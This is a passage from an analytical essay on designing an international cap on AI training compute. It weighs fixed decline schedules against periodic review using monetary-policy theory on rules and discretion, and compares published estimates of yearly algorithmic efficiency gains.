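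The argument for permanent staff also applies to a compute cap, but much of Erben and colleagues' other advice does not. They want the EU threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They regard lowering it as a last resort, partly because a lower threshold would bring in many older models. Some error in the EU threshold is also tolerable, since the EU's AI Office can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. A cap on new training, by contrast, would normally be lowered, and setting it too high would make a dangerous run legal.

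Their worry about older models applies only to some caps. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above the threshold, so a cut would not make existing models illegal. Miotti's treaty would also prohibit possessing and using systems above the threshold. If the parties cut the threshold from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a model trained lawfully with 5 × 10^23 would become illegal, even though it had not become more capable. Unless the treaty exempted such models, their owners would have a strong reason to oppose cuts.

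### The cost of delay

Let I be the interval between resets and L the lag between the data date and entry into force, both in years. At the data date the body measures an efficiency gain of G since the base year. With no safety margin, it sets the cap at C0 / G. By the time this cap takes effect, efficiency has grown by a further factor of a^L, where a is the yearly growth factor. Drift therefore starts at a^L instead of 1. It then rises for another I years:

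Drift just before the next reset = a^(I + L)

With yearly reviews and a six-month lag, the exponent is 1.5. Drift ranges from 1.7 to 5.2 if efficiency triples each year, and from 2.4 to 14.7 if efficiency grows sixfold. At a growth rate of 60, the highest estimate in *The Closing Window*, drift would peak at about 465. The margin of 2 in the worked example would halve these figures, which still leaves a peak of 2.6 at threefold growth.

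In the early years, delay puts review at a disadvantage against even a mediocre schedule. The table shows the highest drift in each year under a schedule that cuts the cap to a third of its previous level every year, and under yearly reviews with a six-month lag and no margin. Both start with the correct cap and first change it after one year.

| Yearly efficiency growth | Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
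|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Schedule | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | Review | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Schedule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Review | 3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | Schedule | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 6 | Review | 6 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

If the forecast is right, the schedule outperforms review indefinitely. If efficiency grows twice as fast as forecast, the schedule still has the lower peak in the second year, but review does better from the third year on. The gap then widens quickly because the schedule's error doubles every year, while the error under review stays the same.

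### Reducing the delay

A treaty can shorten the interval or the lag. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a survey of treaty proposals, Heim and Koessler argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The table shows the drift just before a reset, again with no margin.

| Interval | Lag | Drift at threefold growth | Drift at sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 5.2 | 14.7 |
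| 1 year | 3 months | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Cutting the lag by three months lowers the peak by the same amount as cutting the interval by three months, without adding decisions. But it leaves less time for analysis, political approval or notice. Less analysis makes the estimate less reliable, and less notice causes more disruption for developers. Reviews every two months with a six-month lag would require the body to run three cycles at once. Its staff would be collecting data for one cap while governments considered another and developers prepared for a third.

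Frequent reviews also make efficiency gains harder to measure. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles in about seven and a half months. The two methods of calculating a model's training compute can give results that differ by a factor of two, so over six months the measurement error for a single model could be larger than the gain the body wants to detect. Averaging over many models would help, but few large training runs would finish between frequent reviews.

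The body can also project the trend forward, so that the cap is right at a date later than the data date. If it expects efficiency to grow by a factor of p each year until the next reset, it sets the cap at C0 / (G × p^(I + L)), and drift just before that reset is (a/p)^(I + L). In the running example, with yearly reviews, a six-month lag and p = 3, the cap based on the second year's data would be 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. If the forecast is correct, drift rises from one third at the start of the period to 1 at the end, so developers face an unnecessarily strict cap in the early months. Projecting only to the day the cap takes effect would give a cap of 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, with drift rising from 1 to 3.

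Projecting efficiency growth makes review depend on a forecast, which it was supposed to avoid, but each forecast has to last only eighteen months. If the body projected threefold growth a year and efficiency grew sixfold a year, drift would be 2.8 at the end of that period. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, drift would be 0.35. Under a fixed schedule, the same forecasting errors would produce a drift of 8 or one eighth after three years, and the error would keep growing.

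*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends a similar projection, but upward, for a reporting threshold. With reviews every six months, the regulator would set the threshold high enough to allow the compute of the largest runs to double before the next review. A body that administers a cap could also use its efficiency forecasts to publish projected ranges like those mentioned earlier. Developers would get some of the predictability of a schedule, although they could not rely on any particular figure.

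### Correcting errors and reopening the bargain

Review is most valuable when nobody can forecast efficiency well, because it can correct both overestimates and underestimates. Suppose the body in the example found a twentyfold gain after two years, when the true gain was ninefold, and set the cap at 5 × 10^22 FLOP. If it measured correctly a year later, it would find a 27-fold gain and set the cap at 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The cap would fall by about a quarter that year, instead of by two-thirds as it would have without the mistake, and the mistake would have no further effect.

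This flexibility would be especially useful alongside the ban on algorithm research that Scher and colleagues propose, because a review body could measure whatever progress continued and lower the cap accordingly. The body could also respond to evidence of danger, for example by proposing a deeper cut than the efficiency figures alone would justify if tests showed that models trained with far less compute than the cap allows could help automate AI research.

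The drawback is that governments have to settle the same dispute at every review. They may agree on a strict cap during a crisis, then have to decide repeatedly whether to restrict their own companies further. Yearly reviews require ten such decisions in a decade, and six-monthly reviews require twenty. If each yearly decision had a 90 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of all ten passing would be about 35 per cent. Missing one yearly review would raise the peak drift from 5.2 to 15.6 at threefold growth, and from 14.7 to 88 at sixfold growth. A government could also withhold consent to a cut until it won a concession on an unrelated matter.

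Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus on the executive council protects their agreement against short-term pressure to relax it. The requirement does make the cap harder to raise, but it also lets a single government block every cut. While efficiency is growing, blocking cuts loosens the limit, because the same amount of compute can train a more capable model.

Negotiators could leave less to dispute by fixing the intended level of effective compute and the safety margin in the treaty, so that each review would only have to establish how much efficiency had grown. Neither Miotti nor Al Ramiah and colleagues define their target this precisely, so each review under their proposals could reopen the question of how much capability to allow. Even with a fixed target, governments that disliked a new cap could challenge the efficiency estimate behind it.

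## What monetary policy teaches about rules and discretion

Economists have long debated whether a central bank should follow a rule set in advance or decide at each meeting how much inflation to allow. Their best-known result is that deciding meeting by meeting can lead to a worse outcome, even when officials are competent, are well informed and agree on their aims. If the result carries over to a compute cap, better evidence alone would not make repeated reviews work.

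### Time inconsistency

The EU faced pressure to soften its emissions cuts once they began to hurt. This is an example of time inconsistency, the temptation to break a promise that was sensible to make. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) traced the problem to expectations. People act on what they expect the government to do later. When the government then chooses afresh, they have already acted, so it ignores how expectations of its choice affected their earlier decisions. Each choice is the best one at the time, but together they are worse than a plan the government could have bound itself to at the start.

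A simple example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but once houses exist, the government would rather pay for dams than let them flood. People would live elsewhere if they were sure the government would never build dams. Because they expect it to build them, they settle on the plain and the government pays for the dams. A law against building houses there would prevent this. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* extends the same reasoning to bank regulation and taxation.

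Kydland and Prescott also applied the idea to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

Unemployment = natural rate − λ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here λ is a positive constant. A government that wants lower unemployment is tempted to create surprise inflation, but people who understand this temptation expect the extra inflation, so unemployment stays where it was.

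Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the temptation into a single formula. If π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, society's cost in each period is

Cost = (k/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of a surprise. A central bank that takes expectations as given raises inflation until the extra harm, kπ, equals the extra benefit, b, which gives π = b/k. The public can work this out, so the surprise disappears and only the harm remains. The table shows the result for k = 1 and b = 6, with inflation in per cent.

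| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank is bound to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank promises zero and breaks the promise | 0 | 6 | −18 |
| The bank is free to choose and everyone knows it | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Barro and Gordon then considered whether the fear of losing public trust could replace a binding rule. In their model, after a broken promise people expect the higher inflation for one period and then trust the bank again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the bank 18 now and loses it 18 in the next period. The bank gives future losses a weight q below 1, so the later loss is too small to make it keep that promise. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is (b/k)(1 − q)/(1 + q). In the example this is about 0.3 per cent if q is 0.9, and 2 per cent if q is 0.5. Barro and Gordon expect q to fall in wartime, when governments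 care most about the present.

### The temptation at a cap review

The flood-plain argument applies to a compute cap with few changes, although neither paper concerns AI. In an invented example, governments have agreed by treaty to cut the cap next year, and developers are deciding how much hardware to buy. If governments postpone the cut, they lose 4 units from the added risk. If they make it on time, they lose nothing if developers have prepared for the lower cap, but 6 units if developers have bought extra chips for larger runs, because those chips would stand idle. Governments that decide on the day would therefore make the cut if developers had prepared and postpone it if they had bought the extra chips. Developers who foresee this buy the chips, so governments postpone the cut and lose 4 units. If the treaty had ruled out postponement, developers would have bought less and governments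 would have lost nothing.

At the next review, governments face the same choice about lowering the cap, with more hardware in place. Postponing the cut can look reasonable each time, because one more permitted run may add little risk and its benefits arrive soon. A race between states would make leniency more tempting, just as a recession or a war makes surprise inflation more tempting in Barro and Gordon's model.

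A large AI developer may own enough hardware to affect a review, whereas a single house on the flood plain would not persuade a government to build a dam. However, chips bought for training can also run existing models for customers, so a cut would waste less of the investment than the example assumes. Negotiators could also copy the law against building on the plain by lowering the cluster speed limits proposed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* together with the cap. Developers then could not build clusters whose idle capacity would later be used to argue for leniency.

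Policy can also change the trend its forecasts rely on. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that estimated how firms invest, chose an investment tax credit on that basis, and revised both after firms had adapted. In one simulation, the economy did better for two rounds, then deteriorated until it was worse off than with no credit. In another, fluctuations grew with every round. A compute cap might affect algorithmic efficiency in a similar way. Developers who cannot use more computation have more reason to look for better algorithms, although they also have less computation for experiments. Efficiency growth measured before a treaty is therefore an unreliable basis for a schedule. A review body could measure the new rate, but its next cut might change the rate again.

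Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when officials depart from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that the US Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. The same delay for a compute cap would make loosening it much less tempting. Planning and completing a training run takes at most about eighteen months, according to the Joint Research Centre's figures, so a looser cap would come too late to help a project already under way. But if the delay also applied to cuts, drift could rise ninefold in the running example before a correction took effect, so the delay should apply only to raising the cap.

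### From fixed money growth to a responsive formula

Friedman (1965), in *A Program for Monetary Stability*, distrusted central bankers' discretion for a different reason. The United States set up the Federal Reserve in 1914 largely to prevent banking panics, but in 1933 it suffered the worst panic in its history, after the money supply had fallen by about a third in four years. Friedman thought that even the most able and public-spirited officials might have made the same mistakes, so he blamed a system that gave a few people so much power. But he also describes the money supply falling by about a third between 1839 and 1843, after the country's central bank had lost its charter, so taking power away from officials does not rule out a disaster of that size.

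Friedman proposed making the money supply grow by the same percentage every year. The equivalent for a compute cap is a fixed decline schedule. He favored a rule because officials did not know how strongly or how soon their actions would affect the economy. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules holds even if officials know both. Friedman also believed that uncertainty in the late nineteenth century over whether gold or silver would be the monetary standard did more harm than either standard would have done. Developers might similarly prefer a slightly wrong schedule to a cap they could not predict, although predictability would not make a loose cap safer.

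Fixed money growth keeps prices stable only if money has a steady relation to spending. Velocity is the number of times a unit of money is spent in a year, and to a close approximation:

Money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

If output grows by 3 per cent a year and velocity is constant, 3 per cent money growth keeps prices stable. If velocity instead grows by 4 per cent a year, the same rule produces 4 per cent inflation. Algorithmic efficiency is the equivalent of velocity under a compute cap, because it increases what a given amount of compute can achieve.

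In the United States, the velocity of money grew at changing rates in the decades after the Second World War, so Friedman's rule of constant money growth would not have kept prices stable. Most central banks now give the money supply little weight. Friedman conceded to the Financial Times in 2003 that using the quantity of money as a target "has not been a success" (quoted in Mises Wire's *Friedman changes his mind*). Defenders of the rule can reply that steady money growth of 2 or 3 per cent would have prevented the inflation of the 1960s and 1970s, and that velocity would then have been steadier. A fixed schedule for lowering the compute cap has no similar defence, because a steady decline in the cap would not make research progress steady.

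The success of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is little evidence for following a fixed rule to the letter. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, reports that the bank announced a money target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Its reputation did not suffer, because it explained the misses to specialists who understood them.

Errors in a compute schedule would also be much larger. If velocity grows four percentage points a year faster than forecast, prices are about 22 per cent too high after five years. If algorithmic efficiency grows by twice the forecast factor each year, the cap allows 32 times the intended effective compute after five years.

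A rule can instead respond to data. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the Federal Reserve's short-term interest rate:

Interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap + 2

All the quantities are percentages, and the output gap is how far output lies above its trend. When inflation is 2 per cent and output is on trend, the formula gives an interest rate of 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 4 per cent, the rate rises to 7 per cent. The Federal Reserve's actual rate stayed close to the formula's rate from 1987 to 1992, except after the stock-market crash of October 1987.

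Taylor also describes a comparison of policy rules in nine multi-country economic models. The best coefficients differed between models, but rules that responded to prices and output generally kept both steadier than rules that targeted the money supply or exchange rate. These simulations are weaker evidence than the actual failure of money targets, but they support the same conclusion. Barro and Gordon's theory also allows a responsive rule. When the benefit of surprise inflation varies from year to year, their ideal rule lets inflation vary with it, but officials must still respond in the way they announced beforehand.

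The cap design that corresponds to Taylor's formula is the one discussed earlier, which divides the starting cap by the measured gain in efficiency. Taylor thought the Federal Reserve could not follow his formula mechanically, because officials have to judge whether a price rise is temporary and how fast the economy can grow. The cap formula raises the same practical difficulties. Averaging several periods smooths out temporary changes but makes the rule respond later. If efficiency triples each year and the formula uses a geometric average of the past year's values, the average is about six months out of date, and the cap is too high by a factor of about 1.7.

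Taylor proposes a compromise in which a rule is a systematic plan that officials apply with judgement and keep for several years. He later concluded that central bank independence is crucial but has not prevented swings away from such rules. He suggested that central banks report more fully on how they use rules. A review body could likewise publish the cap its formula gives and explain any departure from it.

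### More cautious reviewers

Governments can also delegate the decision to someone less tempted than they are. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) showed that society can gain from a "conservative" central banker, one who cares more about inflation than society does. In Barro and Gordon's formula, a banker who gave inflation twice the weight, with k = 2, would choose 3 per cent inflation instead of 6. People would expect 3 per cent, and the loss by society's own measure would fall from 18 to 4.5.

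The ideal banker in Rogoff's model gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. Without economic shocks, the best banker would be the one who gave inflation the most weight, but a banker preoccupied with inflation lets employment vary too much when a shock is large.

The same idea applied to a cap would mean a review body that worries more about dangerous models than its member governments do. If governments would choose a safety margin of 2 and the reviewers chose 4, the cap in the earlier worked example would be 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 5.6 × 10^22. The drawback would appear in unusual circumstances, for instance if the reviewers refused to allow a somewhat larger model that could help contain an epidemic.

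*Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* recommends changing the central bank's instructions instead. The government sets the bank's inflation target below the socially best rate by the amount of bias it expects from discretion. If unemployment does not carry over from one period to the next, this works better than appointing Rogoff's banker, because it removes the bias without making output and unemployment more variable. The equivalent for a cap is a lower target for effective compute. If negotiators expected drift to settle at a factor of 2, they could set the target at 5 × 10^23 FLOP to end up with 10^24. A numerical target is easier to write into a treaty than a requirement about reviewers' temperament, and outsiders could check whether the reviewers had followed the target.

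Many countries have made their central banks legally independent, which gives some evidence on delegation. Cukierman and other economists scored the banks' statutes for independence and compared the scores with inflation. In rich countries, more independent banks generally had lower inflation, but this correlation may arise because countries that dislike inflation both protect their central banks and keep prices stable. Posen argued in 1993 that independence does not cause low inflation and that no institution can fix the underlying politics. Forder objected in 1996 that statutes do not show informal rules or how a bank behaves. Binder found in 2018 that on average ten per cent of central banks face political pressure, which is associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

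Lohmann writes that central banks in poorer countries and non-democracies have had uneven results, and that copying a successful bank's formal structure does not always work. A treaty clause declaring a review body independent would be weak protection by itself, because its effect would depend on whether governments had reasons to leave the body alone.

### Override at a cost

In a 1992 paper, Lohmann addressed the rigidity of Rogoff's banker by letting the government dismiss or override the banker at a political cost. When a shock is severe enough to make an override worthwhile, the banker anticipates it and gives way just enough that the government no longer gains from overriding. No override ever happens in the model, but the threat of one makes policy more flexible.

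A compute treaty could let governments override the review body if they did so in a public vote and gave their reasons. In an invented example, governments lose 3 units by overriding the body. The body can keep a strict cap if they lose 2 units under it, but if they lose 5, it relaxes the cap until their loss falls to 3. The loss from an override therefore limits how large a loss the cap can impose on governments. Developers can affect the outcome by buying extra hardware, which raises governments' loss under a strict cap. Economists have found a similar weakness in currency pegs with escape clauses, where the expectation of a devaluation can help to bring it about.

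Breaking a commitment hurts leaders politically only if other people notice and can punish them for it. Lohmann calls such people an audience. Voters can punish a government most severely, but they follow few of the details. Specialists have less power but can tell whether a departure from the commitment is justified or merely convenient. The Bundesbank was accountable to both groups. Germany's regional governments also defended its structure, because they appointed most of its council.

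International organisations often lack such audiences. Lohmann offers this as one explanation for the International Monetary Fund's poor record in getting borrowers to meet its loan conditions, although she notes that some failures may reflect useful flexibility. Few voters would follow a dispute about algorithmic efficiency either. Linking the cap to something governments value could help. In the European Monetary System, which tied member currencies together, a country that abandoned its exchange rate risked losing cooperation on other matters. A compute treaty could similarly make access to advanced chips conditional on respecting the cap.

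### Where a cap differs from an inflation target

Reputation is a poor substitute for a binding rule on AI training compute. The punishment in Barro and Gordon's model depends on people soon learning whether a central bank has kept its promise, which they can do because statistical offices usually publish inflation figures every month. Excess AI capability, by contrast, may cause no visible harm for years. If each lenient decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that ten in a row caused none, and governments might conclude that leniency was safe. Barro and Gordon also note that their mechanism fails if everyone knows when the game will end, which is a problem for any treaty with a fixed expiry date.

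Mistakes are also harder to undo with a compute cap than in monetary policy. A central bank can bring inflation back down, though often with higher unemployment, whereas models that have already been trained remain after the cap is cut. This strengthens the case for cautious reviewers. An escape clause should therefore make the cap easier to tighten than to loosen, which is the idea behind one-way review.

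A central bank also controls its own interest rate and can change it on the day it decides to. An international review body can announce a lower cap, but national authorities have to inspect the data centres and stop the training runs. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either leading state could veto the change first. Appointing cautious experts would improve the proposals governments receive, but would do much less to make governments carry them out.

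The argument about hardware still holds despite these differences, because it depends only on developers expecting leniency and governments not wanting to see large investments wasted. It is another reason to set the target and the safety margin in the treaty, before developers invest. It does not favour a fixed schedule over a responsive formula, since both can bind governments in advance. The experience with money targets counts against a fixed schedule, because the link between compute and capability changes even faster than the velocity of money did. But a cap formula would need an estimate of algorithmic efficiency that governments with opposing interests would accept, whereas Taylor could build his formula on official statistics for prices and output.

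## How reviewers would estimate effective compute

No statistical office publishes figures for algorithmic efficiency, so researchers estimate it from the training compute and test results of existing models, or by training models with old and new methods side by side. Their estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. To hold effective compute at 10^24 FLOP, a review body would, after one year, set the cap at 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP using the lowest estimate and at 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP using the highest. Much of this gap arises because the studies measure different things, so a treaty has to specify what the body should measure.

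### Counting the compute

Most of these methods start from a figure for training compute. Of the two calculations that the Joint Research Centre study recommends, the one based on the model's size and training data is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it processes in training. For a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, the estimate is 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

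In the other calculation, reviewers multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Suppose 300 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, run for 100 days. The total is about 10^24 FLOP if they achieve 40 per cent of peak, but it ranges from 7.8 × 10^23 at 30 per cent to 1.3 × 10^24 at 50 per cent.

The twofold disagreement between such calculations can distort yearly comparisons as well as more frequent ones. Suppose the true gain is threefold. If reviewers estimate the newer model's compute at half its real value, they measure a sixfold gain and set the cap at 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If they estimate it at double, they measure a 1.5-fold gain and set the cap at 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the same method for both models helps, because an error that affects both equally cancels out of the ratio.

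### Adding time to a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard one:

Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

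Effective N = N × e^(pt), effective D = D × e^(qt)

Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p+q) each year. The researchers collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, tried about 90 versions of the formula, and kept one that did well at predicting results for models left out of the fit.

In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and later work usually rounds it to 3. The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the median hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which correspond to gains of 256 and 1.6 times a year.

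The main weakness is that developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, so the data cannot cleanly separate their effects. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls this assumption clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, and gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated from updated data.

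### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become useless for tracking progress once the best models score close to 100 per cent, often within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model m gets one capability number, C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

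Score of m on b = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Reviewers can compare two models that never took the same test if enough other models link their tests.

The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

In this formula, the constant k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from groups of models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They then calculated b for the leading models and measured how fast it rose. With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

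Only three groups of four models each had the necessary data, and the answer depends heavily on which group supplies k.

| Models used to find k | k | Yearly gain among the most capable models | Yearly gain among the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2–10) | 8 (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1–10) | 4 (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7–50) | 30 (20–40) |

The brackets give 95 per cent intervals, which together produce the overall range of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. For the most efficient models, rather than the most capable, their central estimate is a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40. A review body should give this second figure more weight, because a developer trying to get the most from a capped run will use the best methods available.

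### Timing how soon smaller runs catch up

A more direct approach is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this with models from 2023 to 2025. It takes capability scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each level of the index, it lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through their compute over time. The slope is the yearly gain.

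The median gain across the levels is 16 times a year. MIRI's weighted average, which gives more weight to the levels it trusted, is 57, the source of the figure of 60. But the results for individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000, and the highest is for a score of 45. Without that level, the same weights give about 25 times a year. The first model on the line at a score of 45 was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute. MIRI acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week, though it reports that the line stays steep without Grok 3.

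Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments that such a spread shows the method is unreliable. He at first blamed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but withdrew that claim after MIRI reran the analysis without either model and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44. He still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because newer developers train with the benchmarks in mind, but he agrees that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of catching up.

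DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached an index score of about 65 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI and Shah also predicted the smallest run able to reach 65 a year later. MIRI's forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and Shah's was 3 × 10^23, which are 20-fold and roughly 13-fold reductions in compute. People who disagree about a method can still make fairly similar predictions about its results, which is encouraging for a review body whose members start from different estimates.

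### Retraining old and new methods

All three methods so far rely on models that developers happened to build. An experiment can instead change one thing and hold everything else constant. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some result and a new one needs only C / f, f is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured f by training small LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, and small transformers, the design that replaced them.

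The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took more compute, so its advantage grew with scale. Most later refinements gave the same benefit at every scale tested, usually less than twofold each. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another factor of 3.7.

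According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The first version of the paper, as quoted in a discussion of *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, gave a total of 6,930, about twice the present figure. Over eleven years, that revision lowers the yearly rate only from 2.23 to 2.1.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested training data as well as model design. The study took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. From the oldest pair to the newest, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year (1.49 to 1.65), or about 15-fold over six years.

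The two separate gains multiply to 44, about three times the gain Patel and Han found when they changed both together. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 7.9, although the individual gains multiplied to 21.7. A review body that tested each new technique separately and multiplied the results would overestimate progress and cut the cap too far.

### Why the rates differ

Prices are another check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running open models that achieve a fixed score on a science test falls 3.22-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the price-based rate is close to both the 8-month halving time and a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This agreement is limited reassurance, because prices reflect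 the cost of running a model, while the cap limits the compute used to train one.

In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The table shows what each estimate implies for a cap meant to hold effective compute at 10^24 FLOP.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Interval or range | Cap after one year (FLOP) |
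|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data, small runs | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly model design, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | none given | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8–6.3 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of a fixed test score | 3.22 | 1.54–6.75 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
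| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 | 1 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | see text | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | about 60 | see text | 1.7 × 10^22 |

MIRI does not adopt either of its own figures outright. Its overall estimate for the coming year is 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, a range it takes from a 2024 study.

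The cap soon depends mainly on the rate chosen. After two years, a yearly gain of 3 implies a cap of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas a gain of 60 implies 2.8 × 10^20, which a single H100 could perform in about three days. Even Epoch AI's interval for the yearly gain implies a cap anywhere from 2 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP after one year. A body that assumed a gain of 10 would need a safety margin of 5, rather than the 2 in the earlier worked example, to cover the highest gain in that interval.

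The rates differ partly because the studies count different things as progress. The two lowest rates come from controlled experiments on pre-training, the first, large stage of training. MIRI's rates also include later training and whatever small developers learn from bigger models. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others can copy its methods or train on its model's answers, so they catch up faster than the leaders advance. MIRI says its figures do not measure progress at the frontier.

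The estimate also depends on which model reviewers use as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same extra technique. The series appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. The developers use more compute but no new techniques, and the apparent gains arise because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

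For the running example, a catch-up rate is the better guide. The example aims to keep new models from exceeding what 10^24 FLOP could achieve in the base year, but the biggest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers below the cap can learn from these larger models until they come close to matching them. If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP, they would reach the level of a base-year model trained with 10^26 FLOP after about four years at an annual gain of 3, two and a half years at 6, and a year and a half at 20. A treaty meant only to prevent models beyond the existing frontier could use a frontier rate, which is probably lower.

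This counts against a schedule that divides the cap by 3 each year. The figure of 3 is the best known, but it describes pre-training before 2023, and both Shah and MIRI consider it too low for catching up. The higher figures are much less precise, so they are a poor basis for a different fixed number.

### What the compute ratio leaves out

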